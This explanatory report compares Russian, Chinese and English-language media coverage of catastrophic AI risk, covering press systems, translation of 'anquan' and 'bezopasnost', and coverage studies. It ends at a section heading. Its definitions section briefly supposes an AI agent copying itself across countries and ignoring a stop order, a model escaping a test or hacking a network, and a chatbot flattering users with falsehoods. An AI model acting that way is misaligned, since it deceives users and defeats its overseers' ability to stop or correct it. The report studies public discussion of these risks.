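# How Russian, Chinese and English-language media discuss the risks of advanced AI

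## What is being compared, and how do the three media systems work?

Journalists, officials and the public discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in Russian, Chinese and English. Some researchers and developers warn that future systems could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Others think these warnings are speculative, or worry that they distract from harm AI already does. Most people learn about the dispute through the media, and the outlets that cover it have very different owners and work under very different laws.

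In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails", US officials' word for limits on AI. Neither government has fully published what these limits are. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) warned American negotiators not to mistake the quiet debate in China for public consent.

Any comparison has to distinguish what governments say, what media publish and what people think. A ministry may call for caution while newspapers under the same government celebrate new models and their readers worry mostly about jobs. Researchers have also tended to study one language at a time, using different samples, periods and methods, so percentages from two countries seldom measure the same thing.

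### Catastrophic risk and the terms around it

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control over events. An example would be a terrorist group using an AI system to design a virus that kills five million people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a similar threshold of "several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. *Existential risk* is the narrower possibility of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, such as a virus that leaves no survivors.

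Some papers define these terms differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats catastrophic and existential risks as mutually exclusive, because humanity can eventually recover from a catastrophe but not from an existential disaster. "Existential" also covers more than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the death of every human being from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence, which need not begin with an acute disaster. A journalist who paraphrases a scientist's "existential risk" as "AI could kill us all" is therefore reporting only one of several possible outcomes.

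*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to computers in many countries and keep working after its operator orders it to stop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines it by the absence of any "clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts another wording from the same survey, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares a range of definitions and finds no common one. The disagreement matters for news reports because experts may describe the same incident differently, each citing a respectable definition. If an agent breaks out of a test and engineers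 shut it down within the hour, one expert may call that a loss of control and another a security lapse.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what people value. Translating the term into Chinese and Russian raises problems. If a company trains a chatbot to win high ratings from customers and it learns to flatter them with falsehoods, that is a small alignment failure. The worry is that the same kind of failure could do far more damage in *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The worry is greatest for *superintelligence*, AI that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work.

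The AI harms that most people have encountered are of other kinds, such as fraud with a cloned voice, a deepfake (a fabricated but realistic image or recording) of a politician, or the loss of a translator's job. These harms are real, but they do not threaten millions of lives. The usual expert classification does not separate them from catastrophes, because it sorts risks by cause. Bengio and colleagues put scams and biological weapons together under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and job losses under systemic risks. An article on "the dangers of AI" may therefore contain nothing about catastrophe, and a survey respondent who is "worried about AI" may be thinking of a scam call that imitates a grandson's voice.

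### Frames and how researchers count them

A *frame* is the angle a news text takes on what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. If an American company's AI model broke into a stranger's network during a safety test, one editor might write "Lab let its AI hack a bystander", which presents the problem as negligence, blames the company and suggests fines. Another might write "AI slips its handlers, and next time may not come back", which presents the problem as a loss of control and suggests slowing AI development. A third might write "US machine breaches network while Washington lectures the world", which blames a foreign power and suggests that the reader's country should build its own AI.

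*Content analysis* means counting defined features in a stated sample of texts by fixed rules. A researcher might collect every article on AI from five newspapers in one month, write down what counts as blaming a company, have two people apply the rule separately, and report the share of articles that qualify. The result describes the texts, but it doesn't show whether readers believed them or whether the editor chose the angle freely. It also depends on the sample, since a study of front pages and a study of viral social-media posts can give opposite pictures of the same country in the same week.

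### Safety, security, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*

Chinese and Russian generally use one word for both "safety" and "security". Chinese *anquan* (安全) appears in the word for a seat belt and in the name of the Ministry of State Security. Russian *bezopasnost* (безопасность) likewise appears in the term for a seat belt and in the name of the Federal Security Service (FSB).

Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, describes a problem with using *anquan* for both safety and security in *此安全非彼安全* (translated: "Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"). Zhao borrows a distinction from the British and American engineers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. Zhao's example is a self-driving car whose makers say they have dealt with every known hazard. An attacker could still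 install a false update that changes what the car's sensors register. If the paperwork calls everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check the list of hazards and never ask about attackers. Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use another word, *anbao*, for security, but would leave the titles of existing laws and standards unchanged.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) and the Russian word *bezopasnost* (безопасность) can each mean "safety" or "security", so a newspaper's translator has to choose between them. The Chinese sentence *Rengong zhineng anquan shi toudeng dashi* (人工智能安全是头等大事) can become "AI safety is a top priority", which to an English reader suggests worry about what the machines might do, or "AI security is a top priority", which suggests worry about hackers and spies. The Russian sentence *Kompaniya otvechayet za bezopasnost modeli* (Компания отвечает за безопасность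 модели) can mean that a company is responsible for ensuring that its model hurts nobody, or for ensuring that nobody steals it. Context often makes the meaning clear, but a headline has little context. Translation from English can also lose the distinction. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. A literal Chinese or Russian translation could give the institute the same name before and after the change.

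Chinese officials also use *anquan* to mean political control. In 2023 TC260, the Chinese committee for information-security standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Translators for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted beside the English title that *anquan* could mean either "safety" or "security". The standard that followed lists more than 30 risks, from biased algorithms and copyright infringement to wrong answers about China's political system. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list, and developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly.

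In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an *anquan* pledge, whose English version reads "AI safety and security". Some Western analysts took it as a sign of agreement, including Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who saw a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project replied that ten of the 17 signatories had also helped write the standards that contain the political tests. The companies may still care about catastrophic risk, but their use of the word *anquan* is weak evidence that they do.

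### China

The Communist Party directs China's central press. State Media Monitor's *China*, part of an international survey of state media, covers 17 active organisations and finds none with an independent governing board or a charter of editorial autonomy. These include the newspapers *People's Daily* and *China Daily*, the news agency Xinhua, and the state broadcaster, China Media Group. Xinhua ranks as a ministry-level institution under the State Council, China's cabinet, and its president was previously deputy head of the Beijing propaganda department (State Media Monitor, 2026). Funding is a poor guide to control, since direct state funding made up only 32.3 per cent of Xinhua's income in 2025, yet the agency's own budget documents describe its staff as Party people first. Xinhua is also the official channel for releasing Party and government news, so one text may be both a government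 statement and a press article.

Restrictions on speech in China are broad and vague. An older Global Voices summary of findings by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom organisation, describes daily instructions from the Party's propaganda department to state and party-affiliated media, and "a proliferation of red lines" that reached even health reporting. Prosecutors can choose among broad offences such as inciting subversion of state power. More than 100 journalists are in detention, and China ranks 178th of 180 countries in RSF's 2026 index. RTÉ News reported in May 2026 that the authorities also block many foreign websites and filter political keywords. Wang describes censored articles on AI policy, but complaints about scams and job losses do appear.

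Much of the livelier writing on technology comes from commercial finance and technology outlets such as Caixin and 36Kr, from public accounts on the messaging app WeChat, and from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where engineers and students argue at length. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* says that most Chinese people get their news on WeChat, and collects 23 of the most influential investigative reports on AI published there between 2019 and 2023. Critical reporting on AI firms can have an effect. The best-known report, in *People* magazine, showed how delivery apps pushed riders to rush dangerously, and two large companies promised changes after it spread. WeChat accounts are not necessarily independent, however. Chang'an Avenue Insider, a popular account, belongs to the state-run *Beijing Daily*, according to Lingua Sinica.

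### Russia

The Russian state owns the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti and the international outlets RT and Sputnik. *The Kremlin's Expanding Media Conglomerate* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, describes them as wholesalers that supply smaller outlets abroad. Sources disagree about the status of Interfax, the third large agency. Meduza's *Russian state news agencies have sharply cut their coverage of Putin* (2026) counts it as a state agency, while GeoHistory, a weaker source, lists it as privately held.

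*Kommersant*, *Vedomosti* and RBC serve business readers, while papers such as *Komsomolskaya Pravda* and sites such as Lenta.ru reach a mass audience. Private ownership gives an outlet limited protection, because the authorities can pressure its owner. RBC dismissed its top editors in 2016 after covering the Panama Papers, leaked documents that involved associates of Vladimir Putin. The new chief editors came from a state-owned news agency, according to Freedom House's *Freedom of the Press 2017* (2017).

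Russian media law has become much harsher since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *State control over information and media*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), lists laws that make it a crime to criticise the army and the government, and the labels "foreign agent" and "undesirable organisation", which the authorities attach to independent media. By August 2025 the authorities had blocked more than 25,000 websites and links under wartime censorship. EUAA also reports frequent *self-censorship*, in which editors avoid trouble by leaving something out without being directly ordered to, and gives homosexuality and religion as examples. EUAA does not list AI among the restricted or self-censored topics. Russia ranks 172nd in the RSF index and had 48 journalists in custody as of April 2026, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia has slipped even further down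 the press freedom rankings* (2026).

Much Russian discussion of technology takes place on Telegram, a messaging app whose public channels work like blogs. The Moscow Times (2026) describes bloggers there who cover subjects from fashion to anthropology. The government has tried to block the app. OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), from a Polish research centre, reports that Telegram had over 94 million users in early 2026. In the first ten days of April, its availability fell to 5 per cent for people without a VPN, software that gets round such blocks. At least 40 per cent of Russian internet users had one. The blocking reduced views of pro-regime channels by about 40 per cent in the second half of March, and of opposition channels by 17 per cent. View counts from before and after that spring therefore reflect different audiences.

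Telegram is still part of Russian media life. In November 2026 a Moscow court fined it 3.8 million roubles for refusing to delete material "discrediting" the army, according to RIA Novosti's *Суд в Москве оштрафовал Telegram за запрещенный контент* (2026) (translated: "Moscow court fines Telegram over banned content"). Lenta.ru covered the same ruling in *Telegram оштрафовали в России* (2026) ("Telegram fined in Russia"), on a page that linked to Lenta's own channels on both Telegram and Max, the messenger the state promotes.

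Journalists who left Russia run exile outlets such as Meduza and Mediazona. They can write what Russian law forbids, but they need the internet to reach readers in Russia. IPI, an international association of editors and journalists, warns that losing the global internet inside Russia would be catastrophic for these outlets. Their articles are Russian-language journalism, but they are poor evidence of what an ordinary reader in Russia sees.

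### The English-speaking countries

*English-language media* are outlets based in English-speaking countries. The definition uses location because Russian and Chinese state media also publish in English. For example, the RT website that carries *Суд в Москве оштрафовал Telegram на 14,6 млн рублей за запрещённый контент* (2026) ("Moscow court fines Telegram 14.6 million roubles over banned content") links to editions in English, German, French, Arabic, Spanish, Serbian and Chinese. RT and Sputnik count as Russian state media, and the broadcaster CGTN and the newspaper *Global Times* as Chinese state media, in whatever language they publish. The US government has taken a similar view. Ding's *Telling Real News from Propaganda* reports that the State Department formally designated five Chinese outlets in February 2020, among them Xinhua, CGTN and *China Daily*. The rule also applies to less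 obvious cases such as Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine that belongs to a Shanghai state media group.

Ownership in these countries is mixed. Shareholders own *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, a trust owns *The Guardian*, and Britain, Canada and Australia each have a large public broadcaster. Governments do not issue daily instructions to the press. Courts can punish defamation, contempt of court and some disclosures of secrets, and the rules are stricter in Britain than in the United States, where the constitution protects most speech. Discussion of AI appears in general newspapers, technology magazines, podcasts, newsletters and researchers' blogs.

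Conditions for American journalists have worsened, and the United States fell seven places to 64th in the 2026 press freedom index (RSF, 2026). The Standard's *Press freedom at lowest level in 25 years* (2026) lists President Trump's attacks on the press, the detention and expulsion of a Salvadoran journalist, and deep cuts to US international broadcasting among the reasons. The United States still ranks more than a hundred places above Russia and China, though the index measures conditions for journalists in general, not how well they cover AI. American audiences also divide by party, with Fox News drawing mainly Republicans and *The New York Times* mainly Democrats. A study that samples only the large liberal newspapers will therefore miss much of what conservative Americans read and hear about AI, and it is even weaker evidence about the media in Britain, Canada or Australia.

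## What do studies of English-language coverage find, and how reliable is the method?

A coverage study reduces thousands of articles to a few percentages. Those percentages depend on which articles the researchers managed to collect, which categories they chose and how accurately they sorted the articles. These factors matter a great deal for catastrophic risk, because few articles in most samples discuss it and those are easy to misclassify.

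### How researchers make a coverage study

To build a sample, researchers usually search a news database for keywords such as "ChatGPT" or "machine learning", remove duplicates and corporate blogs, and download the text of the rest. They lose many articles along the way. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) began with 1,218,058 links. They kept only national news outlets whose political leaning a rating site had assessed, which left 163,314. They could download only 42,853 of these, about a quarter, because of paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links. The sample therefore leans towards news that is free to read.

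Researchers then write categories, and they can't find what they have no category for. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) describes earlier work by Nguyen, who found that 47 per cent of AI-centred articles explicitly addressed risks. Nguyen's categories were cybercrime and cyberwar, false information, surveillance, and biased data. No separate category covered articles about machines wiping out humanity, so the 47 per cent doesn't show how common they were.

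Someone then has to apply the categories, and two people can interpret the same rule differently. Suppose Anna and Ben read the same 100 articles and mark whether each one mentions human extinction.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: yes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Anna: no | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 90 articles, which sounds excellent. But most of the articles don't mention extinction, so Anna and Ben would agree most of the time even if they marked at random. With Anna answering yes 10 per cent of the time and Ben 12 per cent, chance alone would give a shared yes on 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2 per cent of articles and a shared no on 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2 per cent, or 80.4 per cent agreement in all. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts this chance agreement and asks how much of the remaining distance the coders covered:

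κ = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If Anna and Ben had each answered yes to half of the articles, the same 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Raw agreement overstates reliability most when the subject is rare. In the original example, both coders said yes to only six of the 16 articles that received a yes from at least one of them.

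Even a perfect kappa shows only that the coders applied the rule in the same way. If two coders both count every joke about the film *The Terminator* as an extinction warning, they will agree completely, but their coding of those jokes will be wrong.

For large samples, researchers now often use a language model to do the sorting and check its labels against human ones. They measure *recall*, the share of true cases that the model finds, and *precision*, the share of its labels that are correct. In one test by Allaham and colleagues, people had marked 38 statements as existential risks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found about 36 of them, a recall of 0.95, but it also put about 12 other statements in the category, so its precision was 0.75. Its *F1 score*, which combines recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.84.

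### Twenty-seven countries in one language

That test comes from the broadest study to count existential risk separately. Allaham and colleagues collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 from outlets in 27 countries. They used GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described some effect of AI and summarise each harm in one sentence, which produced 47,731 statements from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these statements by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. The two researchers agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.97.

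The team started with a list of risks that other researchers had compiled from government and company policies, including those from the United States, the European Union and China. The team added a category for existential risk, which the list lacked, and 15 others, because the news articles contained harms that the list did not cover.

| Category | Typical contents | Share of articles that report harm |
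|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election lies | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, mental health, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech, help with weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, misaligned AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

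The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one article can report several harms. The existential share is a percentage of only the articles that report some harm. It amounts to roughly 1,180 articles, or under 3 per cent of everything the team downloaded. A long article about jobs counted towards it even if only one sentence mentioned extinction.

Existential risk's fifth place out of six is less informative than it looks, because the team started with 12 broad categories and dropped the half that GPT-4o sorted badly. One of the dropped categories, failures and misuse in the operation of AI systems, was the third largest of the 12. Existential risk ranks ninth of the 12 when statements are counted instead of articles, with 1,647 statements, or 3.5 per cent.

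GPT-4o's errors probably inflate the existential share a little, since in the test it labelled about 48 statements as existential where people had found 38. Its average F1 score across all categories was a mediocre 0.60. The published instructions to the model also mistakenly define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently copied from the entry for ethical risks. The correct definition, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, appears elsewhere in the paper. If GPT-4o received the wrong wording, it must have relied on the category's name, and its high recall suggests that the name was enough for it to find most of the existential statements.

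The boundaries of the existential category are a bigger problem for anyone interested in catastrophic risk. Chatbots that explain how to build biological weapons fall under content safety, next to hate speech and pornography. An article about a virus that terrorists designed with AI could easily be classified there too. So the 7.2 per cent measures coverage of extinction and loss of control reasonably well, but coverage of catastrophic risk as a whole rather badly.

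Outlets that the rating site placed on the right mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles reporting harms, against 6.8 per cent for those on the left. Europe and the Middle East had the highest regional shares, at about 9 per cent, and Africa had the lowest. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press cared more about harms people could already see than about the dangers of superintelligence that public figures emphasise.

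### Left and right in the United States

A second study by the same three researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), looked more closely at politics. It compared coverage from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Because it used the same database, the same period and almost the same keywords as the first study, it does not independently confirm the first. It covers 12,385 harm-reporting articles in English, of which nearly two thirds are American and only 206 are South African.

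This time they sorted harms into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better, with an average F1 score of 0.90 on 300 hand-coded statements. Sorting statements into fewer, broader categories is easier, but extinction does not get its own category. It falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also covers AI that pursues its own goals, AI with dangerous capabilities, unreliable AI, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. Weapons and mass harm by human users belong to another domain, malicious actors and misuse.

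The risks that outlets covered varied by country. South African outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm, which appeared in 44.7 per cent of their articles, compared with 25.2 per cent in Israeli outlets. Misuse was most common in coverage from Australia (38.7 per cent) and the United Kingdom (38.0 per cent), and least common in the United States (31.1 per cent). System safety ranged from 14.4 per cent in Australia to 21.4 per cent in Israel, with the United States at 20.1 and the United Kingdom at 18.9. The system safety figures don't rank countries by fear of extinction, because a chatbot making an arithmetic error counts as much as one threatening humanity.

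In the United States, right-leaning outlets devoted 43.1 per cent of their articles reporting AI harm to misuse and 36.1 per cent to discrimination and toxic content, compared with 36.2 and 24.9 per cent in left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about socioeconomic and environmental harm (36.7 per cent, against 25.7 per cent on the right). The same category could cover opposite complaints. In right-leaning outlets, misuse included government efforts to "make AI woke", and discrimination included chatbots skewed against conservatives. In left-leaning outlets, misuse included spreading far-right conspiracy theories, and discrimination included mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour.

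Coverage of system safety was similarly split. Right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that could annihilate humankind or escape control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems with guardrails that users could easily break. This matches the 27-country study, which found a higher share for existential risk in right-leaning outlets. But Allaham and colleagues illustrate the contrast with quotations and do not count how many articles took each approach.

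The American "right" in this sample is also narrow. It supplied only 5.8 per cent of the US articles, and three sites, Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, account for about three quarters of those. NewsBusters exists to criticise liberal bias in the media, so its complaints that AI models favour liberal newspapers are unsurprising. Fox Business falls in a separate group, right of centre. The paper also contains some less serious errors. Its list of US outlets includes *The Economist* and Channel NewsAsia, which are British and Singaporean, and its appendix prints the sorting instructions from the earlier study instead of the new ones.

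### The shift after ChatGPT

An older study, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), shows how coverage changed over time, which neither study by Allaham's team does. It covers 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The average number of articles rose from 132 a month in the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 to 842 a month in the six months after it.

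Their software searched for *semantic frames*, a linguist's term for the types of situation that words bring to mind. "Warn", for example, implies a speaker and a danger. A news frame, by contrast, is the angle of a whole article. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Language about warnings grew fastest, to as much as three times its earlier share.

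The danger-related frames also covered crime, weapons and deception, so the team read 400 of the sentences to see what explained the rise. One coder found that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of sentences before the launch and 64 per cent after it. The other found 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from practical problems such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Broad or unspecified threats, which would include most talk of extinction, roughly doubled to between 28 and 31 per cent of the sentences.

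Ryazanov and colleagues report that the coders agreed on more than 75 per cent of sentences before any correction for chance, which is modest. If both coders had rated 65 per cent of the sentences negative, 25 per cent neutral and 10 per cent positive, they would have agreed on about half by chance, and 75 per cent agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.5. Still, both coders found a large shift in the same direction. A changing mix of outlets may explain part of it, because Fox News and the five Indian sites contributed very little before the launch and a great deal afterwards.

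### AI risk on Fox News

*Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) examines how one channel, Fox News, has presented AI risk since ChatGPT's release. Three themes dominated: a Chinese threat to the nation, ideological overreach by "the Left", and a danger that individuals must handle on their own. Hansen calls the combination a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism, and argues that it narrows the range of regulation viewers will see as legitimate.

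Hansen used discourse analysis, which interprets how language presents a subject, so the result cannot be compared directly with the percentages from Allaham's team. Hansen also openly argues for a different public discussion, centred on human flourishing. But the China theme is easy to find elsewhere. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, describes China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" in American arguments against slowing AI development. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI's "existential threat" with two Chinese scholars, allies of the technology industry attacked him for it.

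Fox has also covered the risk of extinction. In *Apocalypse Now?*, its media critic Kurtz (2025) reported on the growing number of such stories and found them frightening. Kurtz retold at length a *New York Times* essay in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worried that an AI might engineer a lethal pathogen. One column can't overturn an analysis of the channel's output, but it does show that the claim "Fox treats AI risk as a Chinese threat" describes the channel's emphasis, not all of its coverage.

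### More recent studies rarely count extinction

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly measures related aspects of AI coverage rather than how it treats catastrophic risk. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading US dailies, finds a cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found less hype than people assume, and coverage that repeatedly suggested AI's advance is inevitable but its outcome is still open. This suggestion is only indirectly relevant to catastrophic risk, though readers who think a technology is inevitable may see little point in limiting it.

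Other researchers have proposed categories that could be used to classify this coverage. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises work by Gilardi and colleagues, who distinguish four stories about AI in the news: existential risk, enthusiasm for faster development, immediate harm to society, and a balance of risks. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) offers an "AI anxiety" index for headlines in European and American newspapers. The index measures how far headlines present AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of people, so a headline can score high without suggesting that AI could cause human extinction.

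*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a dissertation by Horvathova, examines who promotes the extinction story in UK news and whose voices are missing. It is a close reading rather than a count. A University of Nottingham blog post from June 2023 reports more than 2,000 articles containing both "existential risk" and "AI". But a keyword search doesn't separate warnings from rebuttals, or from articles that call climate change the existential risk and mention AI in passing.

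The gap extends beyond journalism. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that almost none of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Only 3.2 per cent of the studies analysed news media. Conclusions therefore depend more than they should on the 7.2 per cent figure from the 27-country study.

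### Does the English-language press exaggerate extinction?

Many critics say the AI industry itself promotes talk of catastrophe. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption makes people overlook data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the industry of persuading journalists to "hyperventilate over hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has imposed the story of extinction.

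*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) offers an explanation for why companies would advertise their product as a threat to humanity. If AI is an unprecedented danger that only specialists understand, industry insiders gain authority over everyone else. Fear can also build support for licences and costly safety rules, which large laboratories can afford more easily than small competitors. The argument is plausible, but a warning can be true even if it benefits the companies that make it.

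The complaint also comes from the right. The Daily Wire, a conservative American site, described coverage of one Anthropic researcher's resignation as hysteria, and objected that *The Wall Street Journal* waited until the tenth paragraph to mention how new the researcher was to the company. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) makes a different complaint, that journalists quote the best-known warners without explaining the worldview of the movement many of them come from, or its part in starting the race to superintelligence. Torres spent ten years in that movement. Both complaints are about context, and one could accept either without thinking that extinction gets too much space.

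Article counts mostly contradict the critics on how much space existential risk gets. In the 27-country study, societal harms appeared in seven times as many articles as existential ones up to October 2024. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* lists six striking headlines, among them "AI could 'kill all humans' within next decade, researchers warn", but six headlines without a total can't show that such stories dominate coverage. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, Diakopoulos, who co-wrote both of the studies by Allaham's team, complained of "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI", according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Coverage at that time may well have been more extreme than the three-year average he later helped to calculate.

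Environmental harm appeared in only 1.9 per cent of the harm-reporting articles, about a quarter of the existential share. This is good evidence for one of the critics' claims, that the press neglected data centres' use of energy and water in those years. It is less clear that talk of extinction caused the neglect, since job losses and election lies took up far more room.

Others make the opposite complaint, that journalists are not critical enough of AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* finds some support for this view in research, while technologists complain privately that reporters are obsessed with "killer robots".

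The most direct reply to the distraction argument comes from an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, which tested whether stories about existential risk make people forget present harms. According to the university's account by Huber, people remained aware of existing threats even after they had encountered apocalyptic warnings, and Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones. This is strong evidence against the claim that readers can worry about only one kind of risk at a time. The experiment didn't test whether existential risk takes up news space or lawmakers' time that would otherwise go to present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) casts doubt on whether prominent extinction warnings have done much to raise public interest, which would also limit their power to distract.

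All the counts are also too old to cover the current debate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the subject as an "esoteric debate" that reached millions of people only in September 2026, almost two years after both of Allaham's samples end. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a column from that month, Linehan (2026) complained that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Counts alone also can't show whether the media exaggerate the risk, because that judgement depends on how likely the reader thinks extinction is. A total of 1,180 articles in almost three years may seem remarkably low to someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent, but any coverage will seem excessive to someone who considers extinction science fiction.

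### What the samples leave out about Russian and Chinese

The six-country study includes no Russian or Chinese outlets. The 27-country study includes 549 articles from China and 196 from Russia, all in English. Allaham and colleagues do not name the outlets or give separate results for the two countries. They group both under Asia, where nearly half of the articles come from India, so readers can learn almost nothing about either country from the Asian percentages.

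English articles from Moscow or Beijing are also an unusual sample of Russian and Chinese coverage. State outlets write many of them for foreigners, and editors who want to impress foreign readers may choose different subjects from those who write for a domestic audience. The team also removed outlets that the rating site considered questionable or conspiratorial. That rule is sensible for studying political leaning in democracies, but it could exclude much of what a state-controlled press publishes.

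A researcher also cannot simply translate the keywords and run the study again. GPT-4o's error rates come from English summaries of English articles, so the researcher would have to measure them again in each language. Two coders could reasonably disagree about whether a Chinese sentence about *anquan* risks belongs under safety, security or political control. The left-right scale has no obvious equivalent in a press that one party directs. A sample of national news sites would also miss the WeChat accounts and Telegram channels where much of the discussion takes place.

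## How do Chinese media write about catastrophic AI risk?

Chinese media publish long, serious articles about the dangers of superintelligence, but mostly outside the Communist Party's main outlets. Party newspapers and the state broadcaster usually present AI as a source of growth and national pride. Commercial technology accounts on WeChat summarise American warnings in detail, but often leave out the claims about China. Readers on discussion sites argue about both the warnings and those claims.

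Researchers have studied this coverage much less than the English-language press. Biały and colleagues found that 8.4 per cent of the studies in their review covered China, against 28.3 per cent for the United States. Kuai (2026), who examined how Chinese journalists see AI and their role in reporting on it, also describes a notable gap in research on the Chinese media. The available studies show how particular outlets handle catastrophic risk but not how often it comes up, so they provide no Chinese figure comparable to the 7.2 per cent that Allaham's team calculated for existential risk in English-language reports of harm.

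### Pride in the party and state media

On 17 August 2026, *People's Daily* ran two matching columns about AI on its front page. One praised what the Party's AI policies had done for people in China, and the other what China was doing for the rest of the world, especially poorer countries. China Media Project (2026) compares the layout to a *duilian*, the couplet that Chinese families hang on either side of a door.

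Provincial newspapers are more practical. Smirnova, Ilchenko and Ju (2026), in *The representation of artificial intelligence in China's regional media*, analysed 343 items from 2024. They used software to find each newspaper's main themes and the words that often appear together, then read 49 of the items closely. *Dazhong Daily*, from Shandong province, mainly treated AI as a tool for modernising industry and carrying out government policy. *Yangcheng Evening News*, from Guangdong, wrote more about international trends and markets. This software can easily miss a handful of articles about catastrophe, so the results are more reliable on what dominates the two newspapers than on what is missing from them.

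Van Noort (2024) found a similar tone in what China broadcasts to foreigners. The study examined the emotions conveyed by the words and pictures in 50 English-language videos from CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm. These were the first results of a search for "Artificial Intelligence" on CGTN's YouTube channel on 11 March 2021, and the oldest dated from 2016. The videos expressed hope that China would catch up with the United States, and pride in achievements from smart airports to coffee-making robots. Fear appeared when presenters portrayed Americans as frightened of China's progress, and when guests discussed job losses and privacy.

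Catastrophe barely came up in the videos. One programme cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's prediction that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. In another, an entrepreneur mentioned people who believe AI will get out of control, then immediately turned to jobs. Van Noort interpreted the videos instead of counting features, so the study has no percentage to compare with the English-language ones. The sample also ends 20 months before ChatGPT's release.

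### Western warnings in the commercial technology media

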